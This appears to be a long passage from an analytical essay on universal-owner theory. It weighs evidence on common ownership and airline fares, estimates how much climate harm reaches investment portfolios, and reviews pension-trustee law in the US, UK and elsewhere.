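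Schanzenbach and Sitkoff were writing about ESG investing in general, but their conditions can also be used to sort the claims of universal-owner theory. In the earlier example, a chemical clean-up would leave a fund with 1 percent of every company $50 million better off. Trustees who support it only for that gain meet both conditions. If they also vote for it to protect nearby fishing villages, they break the sole interest rule, even though the fund makes the same gain. If the clean-up would leave the fund worse off, the trustees could not support it, however much the villages needed it.

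The conditions therefore allow trustees to apply the theory to protect the fund's own returns, but not for the good of society. But trustees may pursue a wider aim if their beneficiaries or trust deed authorise it, and charities may pursue their own purposes. A foundation set up to protect fisheries, for example, could give weight to the villages.

Kahan and Rock cite the same rule as a reason big managers could not adopt Condon's strategy, because it would sacrifice some clients to benefit others. Trustees of a single diversified pool would not face this conflict between clients.

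Schanzenbach and Sitkoff also reject the claim that prudence requires trustees to use ESG factors, because the evidence leaves too much room for reasonable disagreement. They cite Tesla, which one well-known ESG index ranked at the top of the car industry and another ranked last. This example supports their case against a general duty to follow ESG ratings, but it is a weaker argument against considering a specific, well-documented danger, such as the effect of a large bank's collapse on the fund's other shares.

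### Who should make the rules

It may be wrong for fund managers to run a campaign even if it is profitable and lawful. In March 2021, Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street could together cast just under 20 percent of Exxon's votes. If they and a few other managers settled how much oil Exxon should produce, they would be making energy policy for a company that was already obeying the law. Voters can remove a politician who makes petrol too expensive, but a driver with no savings can't remove a fund manager, and a saver can only move her money elsewhere. American legal scholars have given this concentration of power names such as the "problem of twelve" and the "giant three".

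One reply is that investors can ask governments to make the rules. Gordon proposes that asset managers form a trade association to lobby for laws and regulations against market-wide risks, much as banks and brokers already lobby through their own. Lobbying respects governments more than private rule-making does, because legislators can also listen to drivers and oil workers, and can turn the investors down. A law would also bind the independent producers that shareholders can't influence, which would reduce the problem of rivals expanding.

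Lobbying can still give wealthy interests more say than their numbers justify. Fund managers are not a major source of campaign contributions, so Gordon doubts they would have much influence over politicians. If he is right, his proposal threatens democracy less, but it is also less likely to produce the laws he wants.

The reply does not cover the votes that managers would still cast at companies. Gordon defends these votes by pointing out that shareholders can remove directors whose policy they dislike. This makes directors answerable to shareholders, but the driver has no vote, and fund managers cast the votes of most people who save through funds. The objection is therefore strongest where a legislature has considered a limit on oil production and rejected it. It is weaker where investors ask a company to disclose its risks, because others still decide about production.

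### Owning all the competitors

An investor who owned every bakery in a city would stop any of them from cutting prices. Critics of common ownership fear that large companies will also compete less hard if their biggest shareholders also own shares in their rivals.

In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu looked for this effect in American air fares from 2001 to 2014. They treated each route between two airports as a market and started with the standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. Two airlines that each carry half the passengers on a route score 50² + 50², or 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The economists then added an amount for common ownership. This amount is zero if the two airlines have no shareholders in common. If the same investors own and control both in equal proportions, it is 5,000,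 which brings the total to 10,000, the same as a monopoly.

Across the airline industry, shared ownership added ten times the increase in concentration that American antitrust authorities presume likely to enhance market power. When this added concentration rose on a route, fares there tended to rise too. This doesn't show by itself that the owners caused the higher fares, because the measure depends on how many passengers each airline carries as well as on who owns it.

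Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, tried to separate the effect of ownership from that of market shares. The measure of common ownership still rose and fell with fares when they calculated it with real market shares and made-up ownership, but not when they used real ownership and made-up market shares. They concluded that market shares were producing the result, and market shares can move with fares for reasons unrelated to shareholders. The original study also assumed that shareholders of bankrupt airlines kept full control and full rights to profits, although at least one major airline was operating under bankruptcy protection in half of the quarters studied. The link became much weaker when Dennis and colleagues dropped that assumption.

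Azar, Schmalz and Tecu replied that the test with made-up data was invalid because it had failed to separate ownership from market shares. They said that changes in ownership predicted changes in fares when a test separated the two, and that their first paper had underestimated the effect. The two groups disagree about how to analyse the same industry, so the airline evidence is a reason for concern but not a secure basis for policy.

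Some scholars responded to the original study by proposing that investors hold either less than 1 percent of an industry or shares in only one of its companies. This would end universal ownership in industries with a few large companies. Dennis and colleagues warn that it would also make it harder for ordinary savers to diversify.

Later research suggests that the critics may have been worried about the wrong investors. Azar and Vives, in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street was associated with lower airfares, and ownership by other common shareholders with higher ones. An investor that owns the whole market has a reason to want low fares, because it also owns the companies whose employees fly. Gordon had made much the same point, noting that airlines earn their highest margins from business travellers.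 An investor with large stakes in airlines and little else would have no such reason.

But the stock market covers only part of the economy. Kahan and Rock observe that listed companies run nearly all of America's commercial airlines, while private owners run most of its restaurants. A universal owner could gain from helping airlines at restaurants' expense, even if total business profits fell.

Gordon's main answer to the competition objection is that reducing systemic risk benefits other people as well as shareholders. Higher air fares benefit airlines' shareholders at passengers' expense, but when a bank becomes less likely to cause a crisis, its shareholders' other investments are safer because workers, customers and other businesses are safer too. Kahan and Rock accept this distinction but point out that an investor's motive can be hard to establish. If a manager asks every oil company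 to produce less, emissions fall and the price of oil rises. Some American politicians have already accused investors of joining "climate cartels".

One test of a measure is whether it would still be profitable without the higher prices. Suppose a production cut would gain a fund $300 million from higher oil prices and $50 million from reduced climate damage, but cost it $100 million in lost sales. Without the higher prices the fund would lose $50 million, so it is relying on drivers to pay for the policy. A campaign to repair leaking gas pipes raises much less suspicion because it can reduce emissions without reducing output.

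### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, which will differ by industry. On Condon's own figures, her campaign loses money if other producers replace half of any cut in oil output, but makes money if they replace a tenth. The result also depends on how much of the damage falls on listed companies rather than on people and businesses outside the portfolio. The effect of common ownership on prices is also an open question, and airline fares alone are not enough evidence to settle it.

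Both sides of the legal debate accept that an ordinary shareholder may vote in its own interest, including its interest in other companies. They disagree about whether directors may knowingly lower their company's value to benefit those other holdings. A Delaware court has declined to force directors to manage for diversified shareholders, though according to *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), the court also sketched ways a company could bind itself to do so.

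Trustees can meet Schanzenbach and Sitkoff's conditions when the whole fund stands to gain. A firm that runs both an index fund and an energy fund can let each fund vote its own shares. Kahan and Rock say managers often do this when their funds' interests differ, but the firm then has fewer votes to cast for a change that only one of the funds supports.

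## How much of an economy-wide harm reaches the portfolio

Condon's condition for acting compares what a measure costs one company with what it saves the other companies an investor owns. Published estimates of harm usually cover the damage to society as a whole, but only a fraction of that damage, called the portfolio share of harm, lowers the value of the investor's holdings. An investor who wants to act on an estimate of climate damage needs to know this share and how much of the benefit will disappear when rivals take over the activity.

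Suppose a measure costs a company $10 billion and spares society $40 billion of harm. Suppose also that the owners of all listed companies act as a single investor. If 20 percent of the harm would have reached listed companies, the owners save $8 billion, less than the measure costs, so they should not act. At 30 percent they save $12 billion and should act. But if rivals then take over enough of the activity to undo half the benefit, the owners save only $6 billion and again should not act. In all three cases society gains, because it saves at least $20 billion at a cost of $10 billion.

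The measure costs the company *C* and would spare society a harm of *H*. A share *s* of that harm falls on the portfolio, and rivals undo a fraction *q* of the benefit. The owners gain if *s* × *H* × (1 − *q*) is greater than *C*. In the example, *s* must exceed 25 percent if rivals do nothing and 50 percent if they undo half the benefit. The same condition holds for a fund that owns an equal fraction of every company.

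The example assumes that the rivals Kahan and Rock worry about are outside the portfolio. If listed rivals took over the business and earned $5 billion from it, the owners' net cost would fall to $5 billion. The $6 billion saving would then justify the measure.

### Condon's estimate for BlackRock

Condon's oil example is a rare attempt to put real numbers into the condition. Condon assumed that a 40 percent cut in emissions would lower the share prices of ExxonMobil and Chevron by 20 percent. BlackRock's resulting loss of $6.3 billion implies that it held about $31.5 billion of the two companies' shares.

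She estimated the benefit with DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate. She ran the model once with emissions on their usual path, and again with 1 percent of industrial emissions removed every year through 2100. She added up the difference in damage over 100 years and discounted it at 7 percent a year. Discounting converts future sums into today's money, so at 7 percent a loss of $107 next year counts as $100 now. On this calculation, BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of damage, and BlackRock's net gain would be $3.4 billion.

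The result depends heavily on the inputs. The 20 percent fall in the share price is an assumption, and a fall of more than about 31 percent would wipe out the gain. The result also depends on the emissions staying out of the atmosphere for the rest of the century, but a later board might reverse the cut, and rivals might replace the lost output. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification and says a full answer would need a model of how supply and demand respond when investors single out particular companies.

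She also assumed that climate damage reduces a fully diversified investor's cash flows in proportion to the damage to the economy. Her source was a 2011 report on universal ownership from two UN-backed bodies, the UNEP Finance Initiative and the Principles for Responsible Investment. The research firm Trucost estimated environmental costs for the report, which was an early attempt to put a price on the damage that companies pass on to others and to show investors that cost.

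### Harm that falls outside the funds

The 2011 report concluded that universal owners had a financial interest in reducing the environmental damage companies cause. In *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (2023), Tallarita, a legal scholar then at Harvard, quotes that conclusion and examines how much of the damage index funds bear. Total environmental costs can be large even if the funds bear little of them, because most of the costs may fall on individuals and on businesses that no fund owns. Tallarita looked at which companies the funds hold, where those companies earn their money, and how investors value the distant future.

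Listed companies make up much less of the economy than the size of the stock market suggests. In 2019 they produced slightly more than a quarter of American GDP and employed less than 30 percent of private-sector non-farm workers. In Nigeria, smallholders grow 90 percent of the rice, wheat, cocoa and cotton. A drought could ruin millions of them with little direct effect on an index fund. Some of the harm would still reach the fund, for example through a chocolate maker that has to pay more for cocoa. Listed companies' share of GDP is therefore only a rough guide to how much of the harm reaches a portfolio.

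Large companies can also protect themselves in ways that don't help anyone else. A company with offices on a flood-prone coast can move them inland, but people living on the coast still face the same risk. If moving costs the company less than cutting emissions, its owners may prefer that it move.

To measure the effect of geography, Tallarita took BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, which held $1.4 trillion, and traced where the companies in them earned their revenue. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its GDP, but supplied only 8 percent of the companies' revenue. He then used the economist Richard Tol's estimates of climate damage in each country to compare the BlackRock funds with a hypothetical fund whose companies earn their revenue around the world in proportion to GDP. The BlackRock funds bore less than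 half as much of the harm, even though Tallarita generously assumed that companies bear all the local damage in proportion to their local sales.

That estimate depends on which figures are used for the damage to each country. Tol puts the American share of the worldwide cost of carbon emissions at 0.6 percent, while Nordhaus puts it at 15 percent. The United States produced 24.3 percent of world GDP in 2019. By Tallarita's method, a fund whose companies earned all their money in America would bear about 2 percent of its proportionate share of the harm on Tol's figures, and 62 percent on Nordhaus's. Tallarita acknowledges that another set of estimates would have given a smaller bias in the same direction. His figures also leave out deaths. He expects these to account for much of the damage in poor countries, where the deaths of people with very low incomes may hardly change company revenue.

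Delay has a larger effect. Suppose a fund owns 1 percent of the economy and a measure would prevent $1 trillion of climate damage in 2100. The fund's part of the benefit would be $10 billion. Most experts think society should discount climate damage by 1 to 3 percent a year. Tallarita calculates that at 2 to 3 percent, the fund would pay between $1 billion and $2 billion for the measure in 2023. At 7 percent, roughly the long-run return on shares, it would pay no more than $55 million. If the benefit arrived in 2150, the fund would pay up to $809 million at 2 percent but only about $2 million at 7 percent.

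A patient fund cannot avoid this result just by choosing a lower rate, because $55 million left in shares that return 7 percent a year would itself grow to about $10 billion by 2100. A fund that spent $1 billion on the measure would leave its future beneficiaries far poorer than if it had invested the money. This comparison assumes that shares keep returning 7 percent in a badly damaged climate, which a universal owner has reason to doubt. A lower rate may also be justified because a measure that pays most when the damage is worst works like insurance, and people accept low returns on insurance. Tallarita thinks stock-market investors capture only part of that advantage, and he admits that it is hard to tell what rate the market applies to climate benefits.

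A measure that raises the value of the whole market can still leave an asset manager's funds worse off overall. Tallarita simulated a cut in emissions that took $1 trillion (about 17 percent) off the value of oil companies and added $1.2 trillion (about 1 percent) to the value of all the others. He applied these changes to the index funds run by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street that had the 20 largest stakes in Exxon. State Street's $411.5 billion S&P 500 fund gained $2.6 billion, but its $25.3 billion energy fund lost $4.2 billion, and State Street's funds in the simulation lost money overall. BlackRock's and Vanguard's funds gained overall. When Tallarita assumed instead that large companies benefit proportionally less than small ones, most of the funds lost money. A pension fund that holds the whole market in one pool would still receive its part of the $200 billion net gain.

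### Why the two estimates differ

Condon finds that a campaign can pay for itself, while Tallarita finds that index funds have very little reason to run one. They were estimating different things, but their assumptions can be compared.

| | Condon | Tallarita |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 7 percent | 7 percent for investors, compared with 1 to 3 percent for society |
| When the benefit arrives | Spread over 100 years | All at once, in 2100 or 2150 |
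| Harm outside listed companies | Damage reaches holdings in proportion to the economy | Funds miss much of the harm to small firms, farmers and consumers |
| Geography | Worldwide damage | Damage weighted by where companies earn revenue |
| Producers that investors can't influence | Left out | Account for most of the industry |

Condon and Tallarita both use a 7 percent discount rate for investors, so the rate alone can't explain the gap between their estimates. The timing of the benefit matters more. At 7 percent, a dollar of damage avoided in 2050 is worth nearly 30 times as much today as one avoided in 2100. Condon's total includes damage avoided in the next few decades, which Tallarita's example leaves out. His $55 million therefore shows how little investors would pay to prevent harm at the end of the century, but it understates what they would pay for an emissions cut that starts bringing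 benefits sooner.

Condon's result is weaker once we account for where the harm falls and how much of it falls outside the market. If BlackRock bore only half of its proportionate share of the harm, as Tallarita's estimate for its largest exchange-traded funds suggests, it would lose $1.45 billion on the campaign. It would lose the same amount if, instead, rivals replaced half of the lost output. If both happened, BlackRock would avoid only about $2.4 billion of damage at a cost of $6.3 billion.

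Tallarita's evidence on ownership makes it plausible that rivals would respond strongly if Exxon cut back. Listed companies account for only 30 percent of the emissions from the world's 224 largest fossil-fuel producers. Among the listed coal, oil and gas companies in a broad world index, those in which an insider, such as a government or a founding family, holds more than 20 percent of the shares make up 61 percent of the total value, and 94 percent outside the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Index funds would find it hard to stop these companies from expanding.

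Condon's figure could also be too low. Many economists now think that models of the kind she used omit serious dangers. If the true damage were three times her estimate, BlackRock would avoid $29.1 billion in losses before any deductions. Halving that figure for geography and again for rivals leaves about $7.3 billion, slightly more than the campaign costs. Across the two estimates, the plausible range for a trustee is therefore from a clear loss to a modest gain.

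### From economic damage to share prices

A fund's trustees also need to know how much warming they are trying to prevent, because the financial benefit changes with the temperature. Gosling proposes two tests for any environmental or social cause that investors want to defend as universal owners. First, evidence must support a credible path from reducing the risk to a better risk-adjusted return on the whole portfolio. Second, evidence must show that investors can reduce the risk without exposing their clients to excessive costs. He applies both tests to investors' most common climate goal, limiting warming to 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels.

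Present policies would lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century. Studies reviewed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, found that holding warming below 2°C instead would raise world GDP in 2100 by 2 to 13 percent. Limiting warming to below 1.5°C rather than 2°C would add less than 5 percent, with a median estimate of around 2 percent.

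The effect on share prices is less certain, and in some investors' models shareholders do better if the world warms. Norges Bank Investment Management once estimated that the costs of moving away from fossil fuels would take 1 percent off the Norwegian fund's portfolio if warming reached 3°C, 4 percent if governments held it to 2°C and 8 percent if they held it to 1.5°C. It estimated that physical damage would take off only 4 percent at about 4°C of warming. Taken at face value, these figures would give the fund, one of the world's clearest universal owners, a financial reason to oppose strict climate policy.

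Gosling agrees with critics from the British actuarial profession and the University of Exeter that such figures are complacent. The models include nearly all the early costs of cutting emissions, but discount the later damage heavily and leave much of it out. Norges Bank Investment Management, however, calculates in its own climate plan that the fund would lose more if governments delayed action than if they kept the world on a 2°C path throughout.

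Newer research suggests that portfolios would gain a lot from avoiding the worst warming and little from limiting it further. Riccardo Rebonato and colleagues estimated in 2024 that global shares would be worth 27 percent more with 2°C of warming than with 3.3°C, but only about 4 percent more than with 2.5°C. A study by the consultancy Ortec Finance and a team of actuaries found that portfolios would be worth over 60 percent more after an orderly transition that held warming to 2°C than with 4°C of warming. Gosling concludes that shareholders would benefit if the world moved from its present path to 2°C or below, but he thinks the financial benefit of going further, to 1.5°C, is very uncertain.

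These results also show that the portfolio bears a larger share of the harm as the harm becomes more severe. At moderate levels of warming, large companies in rich countries can adapt, while farmers in poor countries bear much of the damage. At 4°C, the companies' customers, suppliers and insurers would be in trouble too. Critics of the standard models cited by Gosling argue that the worst damage lies in unlikely outcomes that are obscured in average figures, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. If they are right, a fund gains more from reducing the chance of extreme warming than from slightly lowering the expected temperature. But estimates that include such tipping points are poorly supported. Gosling describes the formula that Rebonato and colleagues used for them as fairly arbitrary.

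Sierra Club's *The Long Term Will Be Decided Now* (2025) argues that investors pay too much attention to the climate risks of individual companies and too little to the greater threat to the economy and to their long-term returns. Economic research gives some support to this view for warming of 3°C or more. But an investor deciding how to vote at one oil company needs to know more than the size of the threat to the economy.

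Gosling's second test gives climate-minded investors more trouble, because he finds that they have very little power to change the climate. He still thinks that the danger of runaway warming lets fiduciaries adopt a climate goal in good faith, provided it is a modest one, and he recommends four kinds of action:

- Encourage companies to prepare for a low-carbon economy, as far as this is consistent with their own financial success.
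- Support sound climate policy, and press companies to bring their lobbying into line with their public promises.
- Put a limited part of the portfolio, for example 5 percent or less, into investments that can credibly reduce climate risk.
- Improve the models that investors use, so that share prices reflect both the physical damage and the costs of the transition.

Only some of the actions on Gosling's list depend on universal-owner theory. A shareholder with all her savings in one company could support the first action, since the company itself stands to gain. Better models help any investor who wants to pay the right price for a share. The theory matters more for policy, because a law that limits emissions may cost an oil company money and still benefit the portfolio. The list includes nothing like Condon's campaign, in which investors knowingly reduce the value of a company they own by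 20 percent.

### Which risks suit the theory best

The 2008 financial crisis is a better case for universal-owner theory, because share prices fell much further than output. Prices later recovered, so investors who held their shares lost much less in the long run, but a pension fund that had to sell in early 2009 could not get that money back. A banking crisis does serious damage to listed companies within months, and regulators already list the banks whose failure could cause one.

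Suppose a safety measure costs a large bank $10 billion and would spare society $40 billion of losses two years from now. Half of those losses would reach listed companies, and smaller lenders that take over the risky business would undo a fifth of the benefit. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the saving to the bank's owners is worth about $14 billion today, so they should support the measure. If the same harm were 77 years away, as in Tallarita's example, the saving would be worth less than $90 million, and the owners would have no financial reason to support the measure. Society would still gain at a discount rate of 1 percent, because the $32 billion of harm avoided would be worth about $15 billion today. At 2 percent, it would be worth only about $7 billion, which is less than the measure costs.

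The theory is weakest for harm that builds up slowly, falls mainly on poor people and comes from an activity that many unlisted producers can take over. Much of the damage from moderate warming fits that description. The theory fits extreme warming better because it would affect most of what a fund owns. Even then, the long delay makes preventing it worth less to investors, and rivals can undo part of any one company's emissions cuts.

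A campaign that passes the test must also be better than the alternatives. Rose (2024), in *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship*, doubts that such campaigns would usually raise a portfolio's risk-adjusted value, and points out that diversified investors have other ways to deal with harm that one of their companies does to another. If spending $2 million to support a pollution law would help a fund more than spending it on a shareholder campaign, the fund should support the law, even if the campaign would also make money.

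For climate change, the estimates support inexpensive steps that make 3°C or 4°C of warming less likely, above all backing laws that apply to every producer. They don't show that a fund should make an oil company give up a fifth of its value. A trustee who proposed that would need evidence that rivals won't replace most of the lost output and that enough of the avoided damage would otherwise have reached the fund's own holdings.

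## What the law requires, allows and forbids

Judges in the United States and Britain agree that pension money exists to pay pensions, but they have said much less about whether trustees may protect that money by trying to change how companies across the market behave. A trustee may therefore be confident that a campaign of this kind would raise the value of the whole fund and still not know whether the law allows it.

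### What fiduciaries must do

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs retirement plans run by private employers in the United States. According to the Department of Labor's *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020), fiduciaries must act prudently and diversify to limit the risk of large losses. They must also act solely in the interest of the plan's members and other beneficiaries, for the exclusive purpose of paying benefits and covering reasonable costs. In 2014 the Supreme Court held unanimously that "benefits" in ERISA means financial benefits, such as retirement income.

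ERISA's duty to diversify pushes plans towards holding a little of everything, but the statute has no matching instruction about the market-wide risk that remains. A member who sued her plan's fiduciaries for not trying to reduce that risk would have to show that doing nothing was imprudent, and courts judge prudence partly by what other fiduciaries do.

That comparison decided half of a case brought by Bryan Spence, a pilot at American Airlines. He sued the airline and the committee that ran its retirement plans, which held about $26 billion. BlackRock managed index portfolios for the plans, and Spence argued that it used the shares in those portfolios to press companies towards environmental and social goals, turning ordinary index funds into disguised ESG funds. The US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc* (2025), found that the defendants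 had not breached the duty of prudence, because they had followed prevailing industry practice. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Spence v. American Airlines* (2026) quotes the court on the "inherently comparative nature" of the test. The judge called the outcome a "shocking result", according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc*.

The same test protects fiduciaries who ignore systemic risk. Suppose no large plan asks its managers how they vote on risky strategies at banks, and a banking crisis then halves the value of everyone's shares. A member who sued would struggle to win, because her trustees did what all the others did. If most large plans began to ask, a plan that didn't would be easier to criticise. The legal standard can therefore rise, but only after industry practice changes.

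Some savers have sued, claiming that their funds did too little about climate change. Morgan Lewis' *Summer 2026 ESG Investing Update* (2026) describes a complaint filed in March 2026 by a member of a commercial property firm's 401(k) plan, in which each worker builds up an individual account. The member alleges that the plan's fiduciaries chose and kept a fund that neglected climate-related financial risk, causing members to suffer excessive risk, poor performance and higher fees. On this theory, climate change is a financially material risk of the kind ERISA already requires fiduciaries to monitor.

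An Australian claim came closer to trial. Mark McVeigh, a young member of the Retail Employees Superannuation Trust, sued the fund in 2018, alleging that it had failed to manage climate risk and to tell him enough about its plans. In a settlement in November 2020, the fund accepted that climate change was a material, direct and current financial risk and adopted a goal of net zero emissions for its portfolio by 2050. The settlement does not bind other funds, because no judge ruled on the claim.

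In October 2025, four young Canadians sued the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board, which invests their national pension fund. They argue that it has mismanaged climate risk and endangered their future pensions. In 2026, Rissman's *When Fiduciaries Collide* listed this case and the one against the property firm Cushman & Wakefield as current lawsuits. The Canadian case also bears on the duty of impartiality, because the claimants will still depend on the fund long after today's pensioners have died.

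Two academics, Ewan McGaughey and Neil Davies, tried to sue the directors of the company that acts as trustee of the Universities Superannuation Scheme, a British pension scheme, partly for keeping fossil fuel investments without an adequate plan to sell them. They sued on the company's behalf, as shareholders sometimes do when directors damage a business. In *McGaughey v USS* (2023), the Court of Appeal refused to let them continue, largely because a claim on the company's behalf did not suit a complaint about losses to the pension scheme and its members. The court did not decide whether the fossil fuel investments were prudent.

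All four claims concern how a fund manages its own exposure. A duty to reduce the danger itself would go much further. A fund could protect its members from some climate losses by selling shares in coal companies and coastal property, but those sales would not slow global warming.

British rules require some consideration of shared risks. Regulations from 2021 required trustees of large pension schemes to study how different amounts of warming would affect their assets and to publish what they found. Rissman notes that the Pensions Regulator has described managing systemic risk as core to trusteeship. The government has promised guidance for trustees that covers systemic risks. When Rissman wrote, Parliament was also considering amendments to a pensions bill that would provide for guidance on climate risk. Such guidance would make it harder for trustees to defend ignoring a danger, but they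 would still have to judge whether they could do anything useful about it.

In *A Legal Framework for Impact* (2021), a report for the UNEP Finance Initiative, the Principles for Responsible Investment and the Generation Foundation, the law firm Freshfields examined the step from considering to acting in eleven jurisdictions. It distinguished investors who seek a social or environmental result because it will help their returns from those who want the result for its own sake. It concluded that investors who need the result to protect their returns will generally have to consider pursuing it, and may have to act if that is a sensible way to meet their financial objectives. The strength of the duty therefore depends on the calculations in the previous section. Trustees who reasonably conclude that a campaign would lose money have no such duty to run it.

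Walkate and Stewart (2024), in *In the Line of Duty?*, accept much the same rule but are far more sceptical about what follows from it. The World Bank commissioned their research, which drew on about 30 interviews, and the Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment published it. They call fiduciary duty "neither a blocker nor an enabler". If investors evidently faced a material risk that they could act on, the duty would already allow, or even require, them to do so. But estimates of the losses from climate models vary widely, and investors don't have the mandate, skills or budgets to change whole economies, nor would a broader legal duty give them these.

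Walkate and Stewart's doubts about what investors can achieve carry a lot of weight for climate change, but less when a fund already holds a vote that could make a large bank safer. They recommend that investors concentrate on arguing for better public policy, and they worry that exaggerated hopes for investors will distract people from what governments could do.

### What fiduciaries may do

The clearest permission in American law comes from the Department of Labor's *Prudence and Loyalty in Selecting Plan Investments and Exercising Shareholder Rights* (2022). This rule replaced parts of two rules from 2020, one of which had required fiduciaries to choose investments based solely on "pecuniary factors". Under the 2022 rule, fiduciaries must rely on factors that they reasonably judge relevant to risk and return, which may include the economic effects of climate change. They may not give up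 returns or take extra risk for unrelated goals. If two investments would serve the plan equally well, fiduciaries may choose between them on other grounds, such as local jobs.

Twenty-six states challenged the rule. A federal court in Texas upheld it in September 2023, but an appeals court sent the case back in July 2024, according to Ogletree Deakins' *DOL Plans To Replace ESG Rule For Retirement Plan Fiduciaries* (2025). The Texas court had relied on the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, which the Supreme Court had just ended. The Texas court upheld the rule again in February 2025. In May, under a new administration, the department stopped defending it and announced it would write another, as Lichtenstein, Remmer and colleagues (2025) reported in *Trump DOL Withdraws Biden-Era ESG Rule and Crypto Guidance for ERISA Plans*.

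The department published its proposed replacement on November 24, 2026. The existing rule stays in force until the department adopts a final version, and the public may comment until January 25, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *DOL Proposes Changes to ERISA Investment Rules*. The proposal would require fiduciaries to act with the exclusive purpose of "maximizing" members' interests in their benefits under the plan. It would also delete the reference to climate change and abolish the tiebreaker, which even the 2020 rules kept in some form. Simpson Thacher & Bartlett's *DOL Proposes Rule To Remove References To ESG* (2026) explains that the department doubts that real ties exist and fears that fiduciaries would use them as a pretext.

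The proposal leaves room for universal-owner theory in its strict form. K&L Gates' *DOL Takes Another Swing At ESG* (2026) notes that fiduciaries could still consider financially relevant ESG factors, and that the department wants them to choose whatever best serves members' financial interests after allowing for risk. Trustees who vote for the chemical clean-up because the whole fund stands to gain have a financial reason and don't need a tiebreaker.

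It is less clear whether the trustees may count the gains at other companies. Lawyers usually describe the test as whether a factor bears on an investment's risk and return, and the clean-up would lower the return on the chemical company's shares. But the proposal measures success by members' benefits under the plan, and members gain from the vote. A court that took that wording seriously would look at the whole portfolio. The trustees would still need good evidence of the savings at other companies.

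An older case offers some support for looking beyond the investment itself. In 1975, with New York City close to bankruptcy, pension funds for the city's workers bought its bonds to keep it solvent. Members of the teachers' fund sued, and in *Withers v. Teachers' Retirement System* (1978) a federal court ruled for the trustees. The city was the fund's main source of contributions and guaranteed its pensions, so its bankruptcy would have severely harmed members. The trustees had bought the bonds to protect the fund, and the benefit to the city's other residents did not make the purchase disloyal.

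The trustees in *Withers* had an unusually direct interest in preventing the failure, and each fund knew that its purchases could make a real difference to the rescue. A fund that owns 1 percent of an oil company and hopes to influence the climate in 2100 can't be as confident that its interest is so direct or that its actions could make a real difference.

In 2024 the Financial Markets Law Committee, a British body of legal experts that studies uncertainties in financial law, published a paper on pension trustees and climate change. The paper encouraged trustees to treat climate risk as a financial matter where it could affect returns, even if they could not put an exact number on it. It isn't binding, but it helps trustees who fear that any mention of climate change will make a decision look political. Its approach also suits rare and extreme losses, which can seldom be quantified exactly.

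Charities have more freedom because they exist to serve a charitable purpose. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two English charities with environmental aims asked the High Court to approve an investment policy in line with the Paris climate agreement. The policy excluded a large part of the stock market and risked lower returns. The court approved it because the trustees had weighed the possible financial loss against the conflict between some investments and the charities' work. Pension trustees can't simply apply this reasoning, because a pension fund exists to pay pensions.

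### What fiduciaries may not do

The leading English case on pension investment is *Cowan v Scargill*. The union-appointed trustees of the mineworkers' pension scheme, led by Arthur Scargill, refused to approve an investment plan unless the scheme stopped buying foreign assets, sold those it had and kept out of energy businesses that competed with coal. The judge, Robert Megarry, ruled against them in 1984. He held that trustees must put the interests of present and future beneficiaries first, and that in a pension scheme those interests are normally financial.

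The union's trustees also argued that their policy would help members by strengthening the coal industry and the British economy. Megarry answered that any benefit was too speculative and remote, because even a fund that large would make no material difference to the national economy. The trustees would have had a much stronger defence if they had shown that the policy would raise the fund's value, so a universal owner with better evidence might succeed. But many campaigns against climate change would face Megarry's objection, since each fund's contribution is small.

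*Spence* also provides a recent example of disloyalty. American Airlines had corporate goals on climate change and sustainable aviation fuel, and BlackRock was one of its largest shareholders. The court found that the defendants had breached the duty of loyalty because they had let both the airline's interests and BlackRock's influence affect how they ran the plans, and had failed to investigate BlackRock's ESG activities properly. They had nonetheless met the industry's standard of prudence.

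In its final judgment of September 2025, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas awarded the plans no damages because it found that Spence had not proved any actual financial loss. But it permanently barred the airline from allowing votes or other stewardship for "non-pecuniary ends" that were not in members' exclusive best financial interest. The airline must appoint two independent members to its benefits committee for five years. Every year the committee and its investment managers must certify that they pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance". In February 2026 the court refused to reconsider the judgment and awarded Spence about $4.6 million in legal fees, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

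The case is a poor test of universal-owner theory because its fiduciaries had let other interests influence them and had failed to investigate. The court did not consider a committee that had calculated a gain to the whole portfolio and voted for that reason alone. Even so, such a committee should be wary of the word "provable", because nobody can prove in advance that a vote will prevent a financial crisis.

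In April 2026 the Labor Department told its investigators to prioritize breaches of loyalty and named the pursuit of ESG objectives as an example, Morgan Lewis reports. It also told them generally not to second-guess decisions fiduciaries had reached through a proper process. Trustees may therefore face an investigation into their motives if they act on systemic risk, but they have little reason to expect enforcement if they consider the risk and do nothing.

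Fiduciaries can't treat votes as a formality. The department stated in the same month that shareholder rights are plan assets and that firms that advise on voting can be fiduciaries, according to the National Law Review's *New DOL Guidance Raises Legal Risk of ESG Investments*. The November proposal would apply the "maximizing" standard to voting and to talks with companies. But it would also restore a statement that fiduciaries need not cast every vote, so a plan could abstain if voting cost more than it was worth.

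Congress may put a stricter rule into the statute. The House of Representatives passed the Protecting Prudent Investment of Retirement Savings Act by 213 votes to 205. The bill would direct ERISA fiduciaries to weigh pecuniary factors first, and it had not become law by late June 2026, according to Universal Asset Owners' *Washington rewrites the rules of duty* (2026). Preventing a market-wide loss is a pecuniary aim, so the bill's effect would depend largely on how courts interpret "pecuniary".

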